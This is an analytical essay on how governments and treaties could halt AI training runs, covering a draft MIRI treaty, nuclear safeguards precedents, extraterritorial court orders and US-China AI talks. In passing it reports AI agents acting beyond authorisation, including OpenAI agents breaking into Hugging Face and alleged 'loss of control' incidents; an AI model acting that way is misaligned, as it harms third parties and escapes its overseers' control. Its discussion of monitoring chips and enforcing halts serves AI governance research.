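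Some of what Amodei proposed is already compulsory in the EU. Constantin points out that since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Those reports can alert the European Commission to a danger without an evaluator's help, but they don't show whether a training run has stopped.

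### What cooperation adds to an ordered halt

The 2026 record shows that large developers can stop advanced work within hours and survive pauses of a week or two, so a developer that claimed an ordered halt was technically impossible would now be hard to believe. A developer's staff can also do things that police can't do well, such as finding every copy of a checkpoint and saving the logs before they end a job.

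There is much less evidence about what happens when a developer thinks the authority is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily because they saw a problem themselves. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 only after the written order arrived. An authority needs a halt order mainly when a developer disagrees with it, so it shouldn't rely on the goodwill companies showed in August and September.

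An order can make some voluntary practices mandatory. Halden, for example, could be required to keep an evaluator on site throughout the halt, with full access to its job records and a duty to report to the inspectorate every day. When Halden claimed on day 49 that its chips were serving an older product, an on-site evaluator could have checked the records that afternoon. The order could also forbid any restart without 48 hours' notice. If Halden took away the evaluator's access, the inspectorate would have grounds to call in the enforcing body without first proving that training had resumed.

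Penalties for past incidents may make developers less forthcoming. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit may well be justified, but other companies' lawyers may conclude that investigating and disclosing less is safer. A legislature could reduce that risk by lowering penalties for developers that report promptly and keeping the full penalty for those that hide an incident or disobey a halt.

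## An international halt that states must police

A company or country that pauses on its own may lose ground to its rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An agreement between states could ease the fear of falling behind, but it would separate ordering a halt from enforcing it more than any domestic law does. The agreement would set the limit, and only states have the police, courts and control of territory to enforce it.

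Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote this draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that believes that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. They concede that governments don't yet have the will to adopt the treaty, but the draft is unusually detailed about who would do what.

### What the draft forbids and who checks

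| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The state reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Over 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions such as medical technology |

The limit for further training of existing models is 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. These limits are low enough that Halden would need approval for any run longer than 26 minutes on its 16,000 chips. A run would reach the upper limit, above which training is forbidden, after 43 hours. The full 60-day run would use about 33 times as much compute as that limit allows.

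Each state would have 120 days to find every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a declared site. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of those chips and of the factories that make new ones. The body would have to share everything it learned with the United States and China, which would also use their own intelligence agencies to look for hidden sites. An executive council, with only those two countries as initial members, would sit above the technical body.

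Under the draft, the technical body could order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities in an approved run. The state where the chips are would have to make the developer obey, but the draft sets no deadline for doing so. It also mentions chips that the council could disable remotely, which would require hardware that nobody has built and an agreement on who holds the signing keys.

Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could block a pause on an American run. China's inspector could have refused to let the run start, but the draft doesn't say whether an inspector can withdraw approval later.

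### Who decides that a state has broken the agreement

A state that suspects another of cheating would send it a notice. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. In those five days, a secret cluster of 100,000 chips could complete a training run 17 times the forbidden size.

If the explanation isn't good enough, the council can order a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. The accused state must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

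The council can approve an inspection only by consensus, and it apparently needs consensus to find a breach as well. This could be effective against a smaller country that both China and the United States wanted to stop. But if either of those two were the suspect, it could block both the inspection and the finding.

If the council finds a breach, it can demand more monitoring, require the state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Any member state may also take protective action without waiting for the council, as long as it has credible evidence and the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, the state should try sanctions first. The other members promise not to treat the action as aggression.

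That promise is legally doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and few lawyers would describe a training run as one. The Charter also overrides other treaties, and a country that never joined the agreement would not have accepted its terms.

The greater problem is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage, and rates its risk of war as high. The draft treats force as a last resort, but in a dispute between its two main members, the steps before it could fail quickly because each can veto them.

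### North Korea and the nuclear precedent

Nuclear safeguards have split inspection and enforcement between two bodies for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

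| | Nuclear safeguards | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | IAEA staff | The technical body and member states, above all the United States and China |
| Who finds a breach | A board of 35 states, by majority vote | The council, apparently by consensus |
| Who decides on measures | The Security Council, where five states have a veto | The council, or a single state acting on its own evidence |
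| Who carries them out | States | States |

In 1992 IAEA inspectors in North Korea took samples showing that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images pointed to two hidden waste sites. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, although China voted against. Up to this point the system worked well, since the inspectors had caught a secretive state within a year and the board could act on their findings by majority vote.

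China opposed sanctions, and in May 1993 the Security Council only called on North Korea to comply. The United States negotiated a separate deal in 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme and IAEA inspectors watched the closed plants for eight years. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

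China and Russia have voted for several rounds of sanctions since then, so a country with a veto can change its position. It can also change back, as Russia did in March 2024 when it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored whether countries obeyed the sanctions.

The three years and eight months between the second report and the first sanctions would be long enough for dozens of large training runs, so the AI draft sets its deadlines in hours and days. But it requires agreement earlier than the nuclear system does, because the IAEA's board can establish a breach even if one country objects. Nuclear safeguards were also designed mainly for states without nuclear weapons, while the AI agreement would have to restrain the two countries that run it.

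When states lose patience with this process, they may act alone. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later, without authorisation from the Security Council. The AI draft cites these strikes as a precedent for protective actions. They show that states will use force against a technology they fear, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

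### How states could lose the ability to stop AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that if the United States and China agreed on a halt in a few years, they might by then be unable to carry it out. He describes 15 ways this could happen and judges how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Can governments reverse it? | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods, new kinds of AI that need less computation, and the creation, release or independent spread of a catastrophically dangerous model |
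| Difficult | Untracked chips, scattered chip factories, training spread over many small sites, failed limits on research, public dependence on AI, a less cooperative world |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring, lobbying by AI companies, states refusing inspection, weak deterrence |

The bottom row contains refusal and weak deterrence, which did the most to undermine the North Korean case. Leaders who become frightened enough can agree to inspections they once refused, but they can't undo an invention or recall a copied file.

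The most important part of the argument is that a treaty that halts training before anyone has a dangerous model avoids the problem of verifying that the model was deleted. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves many checkpoints, so a government that deleted everything could not prove it to a rival. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The rival would have to watch every cluster that could run the model, and might keep a copy of its own model in case the other side had cheated.

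The plan would leave existing models in use because Barnett thinks none is catastrophically dangerous yet. His definition of such a model includes any that could help build a dangerous successor or be modified into a dangerous model. OpenAI has warned that its Astra model might have "critical" hacking ability. That doesn't prove Astra meets the definition, but it makes Barnett's assumption less certain. If such a model already exists, an agreement would need to require monitoring of model use from the start.

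The plan also depends on restricting research. The draft treaty leaves training runs of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP unmonitored. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the slower rate Barnett cites, such a run would match today's run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a little over four years. At the faster rate, it would take about 13 months. A halt on large runs would therefore work for only a limited time unless states also stopped people from publishing, or even discovering, better methods.

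The draft argues that this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with and interview. But the largest AI conferences attract around 70,000 people, some of whom could improve a training method with modest equipment. If AI systems take over the research, interviewing people will reveal much less.

Barnett also assumes that the United States and China can get other countries to join. This is plausible while those two dominate AI. He acknowledges that a war between them or the rise of other AI powers would undermine the assumption.

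Because nobody can tell in advance where the point of no return lies, Barnett recommends acting early. Critics could argue from the same uncertainty that governments might build an intrusive system against a danger that never arrives. His immediate proposals are less open to this objection, because keeping track of chips and requiring developers to report dangerous abilities would be useful even without a halt. Restrictions on research are much harder to justify as a precaution. Barnett also notes that his analysis matters less to governments that would accept weaker guarantees. Delaying one dangerous model by three months, for example, doesn't require monitoring the whole world.

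### National orders that reach abroad

Without a treaty, a country can still try to order a halt that applies everywhere. Such an order works best against a company that has something to lose in that country.

The Canadian case began when Equustek, a small maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of relabelling its products and stealing its designs. Datalink ignored court orders, left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from the results on google.ca, but buyers could find other pages or use another version of Google. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two in *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), reasoning that a narrower order would not stop the harm.

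Google obtained a ruling from a federal court in California that Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States. The Canadian court refused to change its order, because the American ruling did not show that Google would break American law by obeying. The order therefore still bound Google in Canada, where it had business to protect.

The EU's highest court was more cautious in *Google v CNIL* (2019). The French data-protection authority, CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 because it removed links about individuals only from European versions of its search engine. The court held that EU law required removal across the Union but not worldwide, partly because other countries balance privacy and access to information differently. It added that EU law did not stop national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing those interests themselves. France's highest administrative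 court later annulled the fine.

The European approach suits a halt on deployment, because a country can shut its own users out of a model and leave other countries to decide for themselves, much as the European Commission can have a model withdrawn only from the EU market. A training run stopped in one country may continue in another, so the Canadian approach suits a halt on training better. An order to Halden would have to forbid the run anywhere in the world. Halden would have good reason to obey if its managers and bank accounts were in the inspectorate's country.

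Clearview AI is an example of a company without such ties. The American firm collected billions of face photographs from the internet and built a search engine for police forces. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for using Europeans' pictures unlawfully. The French regulator also ordered it to stop and delete the data, then fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it complied. The Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to about €96 million.

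Clearview has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. American courts generally don't enforce another country's penalties, so the regulators had no obvious way to collect their fines. The Dutch authority announced that it was examining whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, alleging that the company had ignored the fines and bans. Personal penalties might restrict where these people can travel, but they wouldn't delete the photographs Clearview holds.

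### Data centres and weights in other countries

Suppose the cloud company Norvik had placed Halden's chips in a neighbouring country. The inspectorate could still fine Halden or ask a judge to jail a manager who refused to stop the run, but its police could not enter the building, so it would have to ask the neighbour's government for help. That government might have its own procedure for closing a data centre, or none. It might want to keep the jobs and taxes, or the finished model. Treaties on legal assistance mostly cover evidence for criminal cases, and requests under them often take months.

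Barnett points out that most AI chips are in American data centres but that smaller countries' stocks are growing quickly. He recommends giving small foreign buyers access to chips through the cloud instead of selling them the hardware, which would keep the chips at a few large sites. Under the draft treaty, members would normally refuse to sell chips to outsiders, so access to chips would be a reward for joining. This could persuade a country that still needs to import chips, but would have less effect on one that had stockpiled them or could make its own. Countries may also resent a rule that leaves the chips, and the power to switch them off, with the two strongest states.

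Weights that anyone can download are harder to control than chips. A court can order a website to remove the file, but websites abroad can offer it again. Removing a seller like Datalink from Google's results works if most buyers can no longer find it, but a single surviving copy of a dangerous model may be enough to cause harm. If a developer has shared the weights with only a few partners, governments might still contain them, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

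The draft treaty acknowledges that it can't stop people from using models whose weights are already public. For those models, its limit on further training is meant only to prevent large improvements.

### What governments have agreed

No agreement between governments lets an international body halt a training run or a deployed model. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, comes closest to the idea. It requires each member to assess for itself whether a moratorium or ban is needed on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

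The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' slightly different descriptions of the arrangement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue that would next meet by November, while China's State Council called it an AI dialogue. Both said its purpose was to exchange views on risks and benefits. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

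Neither President Trump nor President Xi promised to restrain AI development. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these limited results may be close to the most that relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would preserve the gap.

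On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were to continue talks in Shenzhen during a summit on 18 and 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests would be a useful start, since two governments can't agree to stop a dangerous model if they measure danger differently. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

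The channel also depends on what each government knows about its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first have to require major developers to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He suggested an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country as a likely trigger. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the company took four days to trace them. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital instead, American officials could not have told Beijing during those four days whose agents they were, or known whom to order to stop them.
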